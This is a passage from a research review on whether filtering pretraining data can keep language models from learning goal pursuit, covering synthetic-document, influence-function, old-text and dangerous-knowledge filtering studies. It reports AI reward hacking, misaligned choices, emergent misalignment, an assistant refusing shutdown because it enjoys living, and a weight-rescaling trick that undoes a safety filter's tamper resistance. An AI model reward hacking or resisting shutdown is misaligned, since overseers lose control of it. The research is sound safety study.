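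More realistic later training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, though some milder effects persisted. In one experiment, the researchers first finetuned the models for helpfulness, which made reasoning about rewards rare in all of them. They then applied reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents about reward hacking reasoned about rewards much more often than the rest. A test straight after finetuning would not have shown this difference.

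Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and their setup exaggerates the effect. They used about 150 million tokens to teach a handful of facts in favour of reward hacking, and put them all at the end of pretraining. The signal was also not distributed across documents, because the documents openly stated what Claude was like and a filter for such claims could have found them one by one.

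### Descriptions of AI systems during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tested descriptions throughout pretraining by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It compared models trained on a normal corpus with models trained on the filtered one mentioned in section 1. It also added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly to the normal corpus. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

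The documents covered 2,671 scenarios, such as an AI designing its successor. For each scenario, thousands of articles, papers, stories and other texts described an AI taking one of two actions and explained why it rejected the other. The models then had to choose between the same two actions, after a prompt telling them they were an AI assistant. A second set of questions had no matching documents. The figures below are for models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

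| Training text in *Alignment Pretraining* | Misaligned choices, matching documents existed (%) | Misaligned choices, no matching documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Corpus without most text about AI | 31 | 22 |
| Normal corpus plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Normal corpus plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The documents described what AI systems do, and the model had to apply that description to itself. It did so readily for good behaviour, even in scenarios the documents hadn't covered. Adding documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others.

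The second row shows that removing descriptions of AI reduced the behaviour. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain this result, since a model guessing at random would have chosen the misaligned action half the time. But the filtered models still chose it in 22% to 31% of cases. Some of this may be guesswork, and some may come from the many texts in which people lie or seek power, which the filter wasn't designed to remove.

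Stories reduced misaligned choices much less than direct descriptions did. The researchers tried old novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a steadfast artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with a special name. The second set did help when the prompt told the model that it was that being.

The comparison is imperfect because the direct descriptions closely resembled the test questions and the stories did not. The researchers also note that most of the words in stories describe plot and scenery. Biographies have the same weakness. At least for models of this size, plainly stating how an agent behaves seems to influence the model's behaviour more than illustrating it at length.

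When the researchers then trained all the models as assistants and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on the normal corpus. The model pretrained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the normal one, perhaps because later training can more easily suppress a behaviour that the model represents clearly. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, and the questions measure which action a model picks, not whether it could carry it out.

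### Working out who wrote a text

In the experiments with described chatbots and AI systems, the documents told the model what an agent was like, but ordinary text often leaves the reader to infer this. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models learn to make such inferences because doing so helps them predict the next word. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who write a text or appear in it, and that these representations then influence what the models write.

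Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one list of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article is a sequence of ten propositions that its author believes, and doesn't state the author's type.

If the lists are equally long and share nothing, a type O author picks from A's list half the time. After n propositions that all come from A's list, the probability that the author is type A is

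P(type A) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

This is 67% after one proposition and 97% after five. The best possible guess after five would be right about 98% of the time. It would be wrong only when a type O author picked all five from the same list, which happens in 1/48 of articles.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 such articles. A simple probe of its internal state could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy after the fifth token. If each proposition was one token, the network had extracted nearly all the information available. When Andreas started the network from the average state for type A articles, it wrote like a type A author 89% of the time.

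The types are a distributed signal. One article may show that its author believes five particular things, but seeing that authors come in types, and that people who believe one thing tend to believe certain others, requires comparing many articles. The network learned this without labels. But the types differed only in their beliefs, and none of the authors was trying to achieve anything.

For human authors, Andreas describes three steps:

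(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention( · | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance( · | I)

A person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention that fits them, and produces an utterance. Pretraining data contain only the utterances, but a model that can estimate the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them will predict the text better.

The evidence for this in real models is piecemeal. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million product reviews without their star ratings. One of its neurons predicted whether a film review was positive with 92% accuracy, and setting that neuron by hand made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas also describes tests by Lin and colleagues on questions that people often get wrong. A prompt that presented the answers as coming from a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt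 full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. The model had the same information stored each time, so the difference came from the kind of author it was imitating.

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that language modelling produces representations that are useful for goals and plans. But a model can represent someone's goal without being able to work out how to reach it. Andreas notes that planning algorithms often search for as long as necessary, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before each word. This is another reason to expect the trouble with long joins that appeared in section 3.

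### What biographies could contribute

A biographer usually wants to inform or entertain, which has little to do with what the subject wanted. The subject's goals matter more here, and Andreas's first claim covers people mentioned in a text as well as its author. Biographies often state the desires and beliefs that Andreas's account treats as hidden. For example, "She wanted to be a doctor, thought Vienna had the best medical school, and moved there" gives a desire, a belief and an action.

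From many such passages, a model could estimate

P(action | belief, desire)

To act on a goal supplied by a user, the model needs to predict what someone with that goal would do in the circumstances the user describes. A single biography isn't enough to separate the effect of a desire from the effect of the circumstances. The model needs examples of people who wanted the same thing in different situations, and of people in similar situations who wanted different things. So the general pattern would be spread across many biographies, even though each one contains a complete example.

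A filter might remove stated motives and keep the rest, leaving "She moved to Vienna in 1896 and qualified as a doctor in 1903." The model would then have to infer the desires, much as the small network inferred the types of author. For an action that people with one desire take more often than others, Bayes' rule gives

P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire)

A model trained on biographies that leave out motives might still infer them, since later events in a biography often reveal what the earlier ones were for. But the encyclopedia had only three types, whereas people want many different things, often several at once. Nobody is known to have trained a model on such biographies and tested whether it recovers the motives.

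Biographies are also a biased guide to what works. Suppose 100 people abandon their studies to start a company and ten succeed. If biographers write about all ten successes and one of the failures, the choice appears to succeed 91% of the time, although the true figure is 10%. A model that learned mainly from biographies might imitate people who take large risks, and expect to succeed as they did. Ordinary reports of failed companies would help correct this bias, which is another case of one type of document offsetting the effect of another.

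### How far a learned character spreads

A model can also pick up a character from examples of that character's behaviour, though each example covers only one kind of situation. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". The researchers finetuned five chat models on questions from one field, such as medicine, with answers that all displayed the persona. They then asked the models about other fields, such as cooking or home repairs. No example needed to name the trait or say that it applied elsewhere, so the model had to extend it to other fields on its own.

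To measure the spread, the researchers compared p_in, the share of answers showing the persona in the training field, with p_out, the share in another field:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The slope β is how strongly changes in one field carry over to the other. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If the medical figure rose to 90%, the repair figure would rise to about 61%.

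For a given pair of fields, models of different sizes and from different families fell close to the same line when the researchers updated all the models' layers. The line also gave useful predictions for models that were not used to fit it. It explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. In one exception, a model's unsafe behaviour spread from training questions about extreme sports to medical questions with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

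Common ways of restraining finetuning, such as weight decay, barely changed the slope. They could reduce the spread to new fields only by also making the model learn less in the training field. Updating only the last three layers usually made the slope shallower for unsafe advice. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the trait appeared in new fields about as often as in the training field.

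This suggests that filtering out examples of a trait from one field may do little if examples remain in another. It doesn't show that a model would acquire a goal in the same way, because a model can tend to give reckless advice without trying to achieve anything. These models had also finished pretraining and instruction training, so they probably already had some concept of a reckless adviser to draw on.

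### Imitating someone with a goal

One objection to all of this is that a model may only be imitating a character who has goals, predicting what a captain bound for E would do without itself wanting to reach E. Andreas largely accepts this for a language model as a whole. The toy network could write as a type A author in one article and a type B author in the next, so it held no consistent beliefs of its own.

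The objection does not refute the strong and weak claims, because they concern acting on a given goal, which a good imitator can do without wanting anything. Imitation also does not have to mean repeating old answers, as the agents in Lampinen and colleagues' study showed.

Changing the character should show whether a goal belongs to the character or to the model. A model that is only playing the captain should drop the captain's destination when the prompt asks for someone else. Some learned behaviour, however, spreads beyond the character or field in which it was trained. After Berglund and colleagues rewarded their model for Pangolin's German reviews, it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The finetuned models in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments gave bad advice in fields where their training had not shown them doing so. Neither habit is a goal,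 but the German replies show how training could turn something a character does into something the model does by default.

The distinction also matters less when a model nearly always plays the same character. Developers usually deploy a language model as an AI assistant, a role that pretraining data describes in conflicting ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most examples of chatbots in pretraining data are well behaved, while discussions of future AI systems concentrate on misalignment. When later training begins, the model's default version of the character could therefore be either sincerely aligned or deceptive. If the model came to play a version with hidden aims for every user, the fact that those aims were imitated would do little to reduce the risk.

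Asking the model about itself is only of limited help. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict properties of their own hypothetical behaviour better than other models trained on the same data, and that these predictions change when researchers change the models' behaviour. This suggests that a model's account of itself can contain more than what it read about AI systems. But a model that can predict its own answer to a question may still not be able to report its goals.

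A model's self-descriptions may even spread the behaviour they describe. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on narrow data, collected its statements about itself, and finetuned the original model on them. The resulting model was misaligned slightly more often than the first one, mainly in tests where it had to act. Finetuning on the original model's self-reports had no similar effect. The model may have learned to act as the statements described, but the researchers note that traits can also pass between models through text that has no obvious connection with them. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

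A more direct test would have a model play many characters with conflicting goals and look for an outcome it favours in every role. If the model was trained on logs and biographies, there is no obvious reason for it to favour reaching a particular port or entering a particular profession, because the people in those texts want such different things. But most of them want to stay alive and to have money and allies, so if a preference did carry over from the characters to the model, it would probably be one of these.

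## Tracing competence back to documents in real training corpora

An ability in a model trained on ordinary text may come from a few recognisable documents, which a filter could remove, or from a broad mass of them. The direct way to test whether a document mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Pretraining costs too much to repeat for every document, so researchers use training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

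### How influence functions work

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled influence functions, an attribution method from statistics, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Suppose that training finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss over N documents. Now give one document, z, a small extra weight ε:

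θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N is the same as adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N is the same as deleting it. An influence function doesn't solve for the new weights. It estimates them from the slope of θ(ε) at ε = 0, much as a navigator estimates a ship's next position from its current course and speed. If f is the log-probability of some text the model produced, the slope of f is

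influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ), gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the loss on the whole corpus rises as the weights move, and multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a change in the weights. Multiplying by ∇f then converts that change into a change in the log-probability of the text.

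The voyage example is small enough to check the formula by hand. Suppose ten logs record ships leaving A, five for B and five for F, and the model learns only the probability of B. The formula estimates that one more log of a ship bound for B would raise log P(B) by 0.1. P(B) would actually rise from 5/10 to 6/11, which increases its logarithm by 0.087. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line.

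H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a large model it is too big to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then corrects the scale along each of the resulting directions. The researchers applied it only to the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

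A score of 1 means adding one copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole text by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. A negative score means the document makes the text less likely.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, which isn't true of language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix that is better behaved, so the score instead describes how the finished weights would shift if the document were added at the end of training, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions and weights. On an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched direct solutions of this narrower problem about as well as a much slower standard method did. The researchers didn't compare it with retraining from scratch, and they expect it to miss events during training such as the formation of complex circuits.

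Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating H and uncertainty over whether finetuning had converged, but they think the most fundamental cause is that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

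### Concentrated and spread out at once

Grosse and colleagues used four models, the smallest with 810 million parameters. In most experiments they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

With the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the 10 million sequences, or 100,000 sequences, accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the text that the researchers were tracing. None of them had much influence alone. In eight examples from the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and no score exceeded 1. Each traced text contained far more information than a few such scores could explain, so the researchers conclude that the model learned to produce these texts from many sequences together.

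One of the traced texts bears on goals. In it, a user tells an AI assistant that it will be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer. One was about bishops in the American colonies, and another was about a coalition government in Israel.

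The 52-billion-parameter model drew on more relevant text. Its most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal appears lonely as the crew prepares to leave. Another came from a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, and a third described a day of chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. All three share a wish to go on living, or at least the prospect of an end. A filter for text about AI would remove the scene with Hal and keep the other two.

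However, the desert story doesn't support the strong claim. The man thinks someone may be nearby and tries to call out, but his throat is too dry. He remembers a bottle of wiper fluid in his pocket, opens it, drinks a little and gets ready to call out again. By the definition in section 1, this passage is a demonstration, although nobody would consider it training material for an agent.

Grosse and colleagues found that when a model plays a role, the most influential training documents are examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. They take this as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. But they traced an assistant's answer about shutdown, and writing about shutdown is different from taking steps to prevent it. The assistant was also larger than any model they analysed and had been finetuned, and their analysis leaves out finetuning.

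They also found that a sequence had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. This resembles the reversal curse (section 4).

### Where simple mathematics comes from

Planning is more like solving a problem than expressing a wish, so studies that trace reasoning back to training documents are more informative about planning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning with factual recall in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

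Scoring a whole pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. They divided each score by the amount of information in the model's answer to make scores for long and short answers comparable.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, which a partial search found in lower-ranked documents.

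Instead, the highly ranked documents showed how to do the calculation. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Among the top 100 documents for the slope questions, the researchers found 7 that computed a slope in code and 13 that gave the equation. At least one of these 20 documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 questions with the larger one.

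The results are mixed on how widely influence was spread across documents. The average document had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall, and total influence varied less between reasoning questions. This suggests that the models relied on a more general set of documents when they reasoned. Yet in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a somewhat bigger share of the influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because memorising a fact requires seeing it many times. They also say the difference could be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the prompt.

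None of this supports the strong claim, because the models apparently relied on documents that show the procedure. A slope formula doesn't show anyone pursuing a goal, so it isn't a demonstration in the sense of section 1. But if models rely on documents for planning in the same way as for simple mathematics, the influential documents will be ones that work out a plan or explain how to make one, and a strict filter would target those.

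The large number of such documents doesn't support the strong claim either. If the sample is representative, a corpus a thousand times its size would contain about 20,000 texts like the 20 on slopes. A classifier could recognise each of them from its own content, so the signal is repeated in each text rather than distributed across them. This repetition favours the weak claim, because a filter that missed a tenth of the texts would leave about 2,000, which might well be enough.

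Ruis and colleagues found little sign of documents that teach reasoning in general. A document's influence on one kind of calculation mostly did not predict its influence on another. Code came closest to being an exception, since it was overrepresented among influential documents for all the mathematical tasks. They leave open whether models can learn several tasks from one type of data, such as code.

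The results could also mean that the models depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant, and partly because most control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning didn't produce the same pattern. They also tested the effect of removing documents, though only from finetuning data. When they deleted documents with high influence scores and finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model again, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted the same number at random. The scores are therefore informative about accuracy in at least one setting, despite the failures that Li and colleagues report.

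### Adding agentic text to pretraining

Neither attribution study traced planning, tool use or work by AI agents. These would be harder to trace because an agent's skill depends heavily on later training, which neither study covered, and its output depends on what its tools return. For these abilities, the more useful evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from developers who added agentic documents to a corpus and compared the resulting models.

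The report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model trained on reasoning but not on tool use. It did substantially worse on most agentic tests than a Qwen model given the same initial finetuning on agentic tasks. Adding synthetic records of tool use during pretraining closed much of the gap. The developers also compared models pretrained with and without agentic data, giving both the same finetuning and then the same kind of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning went more smoothly for the model that had seen agentic data in pretraining, and its final scores were higher.

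This is close to the comparison proposed in section 4, and it suggests that later training doesn't simply erase differences in pretraining. But the model without agentic data still had the ordinary text, with all its demonstrations, so the experiment shows only that additional demonstrations in a suitable format help. The developers made some of these by converting passages of ordinary text that describe several steps into records of tool use. A corpus can evidently contain a great deal of agentic material that doesn't look like an agent's log.

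In *SPT* (2026), Sun, Li and Cheng gave models a stage of training on "skills", which are public packages of files that explain how to use certain tools and in what order to carry out a piece of work. Across several model sizes and methods of later training, the skills improved agentic performance more than general text or trajectories, which are records of someone acting. A filter that deleted every trajectory but kept the skills might therefore leave the more useful documents in place. It is unclear whether the skills would have worked as well on a model that had never seen a demonstration.

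Developers who want an agent supplement ordinary text with data that demonstrates the ability. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes synthesizing 25 billion tokens of tool use and planning to pretrain a small model. This is sensible even if the weak claim is true, because demonstrations can speed up learning without being necessary for it.

### Models trained only on old books

Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date, mostly to study history or forecasting. These models provide a natural experiment because they can attempt tasks nobody had heard of when the texts were written.

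The largest old-text model for which a coding test is available is talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. They tested pairs of old-text and modern models on Python programming problems, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem.

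The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required working backwards, as with the inverted functions in section 2, but in a programming language that did not exist when the corpus was written.

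A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ricdomolm, finetuned talkie on 100,000 records of coding agents at work. According to the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*, this enabled talkie to solve 4.48% of 446 real software problems. A web-trained base model given the same finetuning solved 5.75%. The difference of about six problems could be largely noise, since talkie's five runs ranged from 16 to 23 solved.

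If the result holds up, it is a striking example of later training almost closing a gap left by pretraining. A model pretrained on no text about computers matched, or nearly matched, one whose training text included code. But both scores are very low, and a test that both models mostly fail distinguishes them poorly. The figures are also self-reported.

More importantly for the strong claim, the old corpus lacked software, but its books, newspapers, patents and legal cases contained many examples of people pursuing goals. Finetuning then supplied the demonstrations of coding. These experiments are therefore evidence about carrying goal pursuit into a new field, and they can't show where the ability to pursue goals came from.

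The comparison with the modern twin has other problems. Software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, and in the researchers' tests, training on its raw output was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie's later training as an assistant used modern Claude models as judge and conversation partner, which could have introduced modern habits.

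Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over that last step. They pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books. When they finetuned it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source passage or a short list of function words. A study of goal-directedness would need a similar precaution, because finetuning would otherwise reintroduce what the filter had removed.

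On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a short everyday scene, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% before finetuning, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 48.8%. HellaSwag comes closest to measuring whether a model can tell what follows from what, but it doesn't measure whether the model can choose an action to reach a goal. Other projects have extended the approach to different dates and languages, including *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trains models on Polish text from before 1918.

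Restricting a corpus by genre comes closer to the strong claim, because an encyclopedia consists largely of biographies, events, and causes and effects. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers trained one 600-million-parameter model only on English Wikipedia and another only on educational PDFs. Neither could give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. After finetuning on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 example questions, both could answer in the right format but still scored at chance on a standard test of academic knowledge.

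The models were tiny, and many small models would do as badly on that test, so this result doesn't show that encyclopedic text can't support even basic competence, let alone planning. A third model of the same size, pretrained on synthetic text that included instructions and answers, did 11 to 17 percentage points better overall. This suggests that demonstrations help, but only with answering questions.

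### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies pretrained a language model on ordinary text with demonstrations removed and then measured its goal-directedness, though an unpublished or little-known experiment may have done so.

Attribution can't fill the gap, because influence scores estimate the effects of small changes to a corpus, and a filter makes a large one. In the example with ten logs, the formula estimates that deleting one ship bound for B lowers log P(B) by 0.1. Deleting all five should then lower it by 0.5, which leaves P(B) at about 30%. But B would no longer appear in the corpus and its probability would be zero, so the sum of the scores understates the damage. The sum can also overstate the damage when the fragments are separate. Deleting either of the two logs that connect A to E breaks the route, so deleting both does no more harm than deleting one.

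The model might also learn differently without the demonstrations. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract sequences generated by algorithms makes later pretraining on language, code and mathematics more effective. An attribution study of a model trained only on ordinary text could not have revealed this, because the sequences were not in its corpus. Similarly, a model might rely on demonstrations when they are plentiful and learn from biographies when they are not. High influence scores for demonstrations would not rule this out.

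Both attribution studies also traced the probability of fixed pieces of text. Goal-directedness lies in how answers change with the goal, so a better quantity to trace would be

f = log P(B | at A, bound for E) − log P(B | at A, bound for F)

A document raises this quantity only if it makes the model favour B more strongly when B is the right choice than when it isn't. Influence functions can estimate each document's effect on the quantity, and the documents with the highest scores would be good candidates for removal, though someone would still have to remove them and retrain the model.

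A removal experiment would need at least two control corpora. In one, the researchers would delete the same amount of text at random, to account for the loss of data. In the other, they would rewrite each demonstration as plain statements of fact, to preserve the information it contained. Removing every account of a voyage, for example, also removes geographical information, and a model that fails because it lacks that information may still be able to pursue a goal. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) takes a related precaution on a small scale by comparing models trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with models trained on the same number of words of mixed text, much of it conversation.

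A first attempt is no longer prohibitively expensive, since TypewriterLM came mostly from university researchers. Building the corpus would be the harder part. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A text either dates from before 1931 or doesn't, but whether the man in the desert is demonstrating goal pursuit depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

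## What a classifier that reads one document at a time can detect

Filtering training data with a per-document classifier can prevent a language model from learning some things. The best evidence comes from experiments on withholding dangerous knowledge. Researchers pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus and compared them.

### Filters aimed at a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, trying to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the experiments. For most of pretraining, the researchers deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the total. In a shorter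 final stage, they tried both the same rule and a weaker filter that used a small classifier to keep documents the list had flagged by mistake.

The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance. EleutherAI reports that the stronger filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of academic knowledge, while the weaker one caused no notable loss. Because deleting a lot of text did little harm, the researchers came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

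The filtered models also remained worse than the unfiltered one after finetuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of that resistance comes from the filter. They multiplied one set of weights in the strongly filtered model's attention layers by 8 and divided another by 8, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but changes how finetuning affects it. After 293 updates, the rescaled model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling. On questions held back from training, it scored 54.0%, still somewhat behind the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The filter did keep the knowledge out of the released model, but it's less clear how hard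 that knowledge is to put back.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's per-document classifier for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering the pretraining data with it lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% in models described only as medium-sized. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the models' accuracy above chance. At the threshold the researchers chose, tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss.

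On artificial test documents, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified harmful text more accurately than the small finetuned classifier, but it was a poor filter for real documents. When the researchers added it as a second check, the model trained on the remaining documents scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter for goal-directedness would face the same problem, and people would agree less about which documents to label as positive.

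*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports experiments on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The researchers hid individual medical tokens instead of deleting whole documents. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For deleting whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The largest models scored near chance on two medical exams under either method. Filtering tokens slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

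The document classifier was the more accurate of the two on its own task. Its disadvantage was probably that it had to keep or delete whole documents. An article about farming may contain one sentence on disease, and a document filter must either delete the article or keep the sentence. A token filter can remove just the sentence, but it still reads only one document at a time.

### Why a subject is easy to recognise

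All three filters were designed to detect a subject, and a document about a subject usually contains its vocabulary. It is hard to explain how a pathogen spreads without using any of the 6,000 terms. The filter can detect the document by the same words that make it useful to the model. Current practice also relies on recognisable content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and promises detection of individual harms in future.

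Filters for behaviour have worked less well than filters for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Goal-directedness is an ability and fits neither description exactly, but if models learn much of it from ordinary biographies and reports, it doesn't come from a small subset.

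Even a filter for a subject has to catch almost everything, including when the subject is a foreign language, which is about as easy to recognise as a subject can be. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that supposedly English corpora contained less than 1% foreign text. That share is within the error rate of good language classifiers, but it amounts to hundreds of millions of tokens. How well a model handled another language depended strongly on how much of that language was in its training data.

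*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports some cross-lingual competence that leakage apparently can't explain. An audit of the corpora behind single-language models found at most about 1 MB of English in 1,000 MB of text, which the researchers consider far too little to explain their results. If they are right, the competence must come from text in the permitted language. A better classifier would fix the leak that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found, but it would not remove this competence, because the documents that produce it are already correctly labelled.

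### Ten thousand weak clues

Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from learning that people who prepare carefully tend to succeed. Suppose also that a feature, such as a successful person's early preparation, appears in 55% of relevant documents if this pattern holds and in 50% if it doesn't. Assume the two possibilities are equally likely before any documents are read.

After one document with the feature, the probability that the pattern holds is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.50), or 52.4%. After one document without it, the probability is 47.4%. The best guess is therefore "holds" in the first case and "doesn't hold" in the second, and it is right with probability

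½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.525

No classifier, however large or well trained, can do better than this from a single document. The best possible classifier assigns only two scores, 47.4% and 52.4%. A threshold between them deletes every document with the feature, and any other threshold deletes all the documents or none.

To see what the documents carry together, it helps to measure evidence by the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. If the pattern holds, each document adds on average

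0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005 nats

Ten thousand independent documents together provide about 50 nats of evidence, which makes the odds in favour of the pattern more than 10²¹ to 1. A reader who saw all of them could be practically certain of the pattern, even though each document gives only very slight evidence for it.

The signal survives fairly well even if a filter looking for something unrelated to the feature happens to delete 90% of the documents. The remaining thousand would still carry about 5 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 150 to 1, though with so few documents the evidence would favor the wrong conclusion by chance about 6% of the time.

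Deleting every document with the feature would remove the signal, because the remaining documents would all lack the feature whether or not the pattern held. But it would also delete 55% of the relevant text. The developer could instead delete only enough of these documents to even out the split, but that requires counting across the corpus, which the next section discusses.

These figures hold only if each document contains one clue. A long biography might contain a hundred independent clues, and a classifier that used them all would be right about 69% of the time. Longer documents are therefore easier to filter accurately, although each deletion removes more text. The figures also hold only if the documents are independent. A thousand reprints of the same obituary add no more evidence than one copy, so a corpus full of copies contains less evidence than its size suggests.

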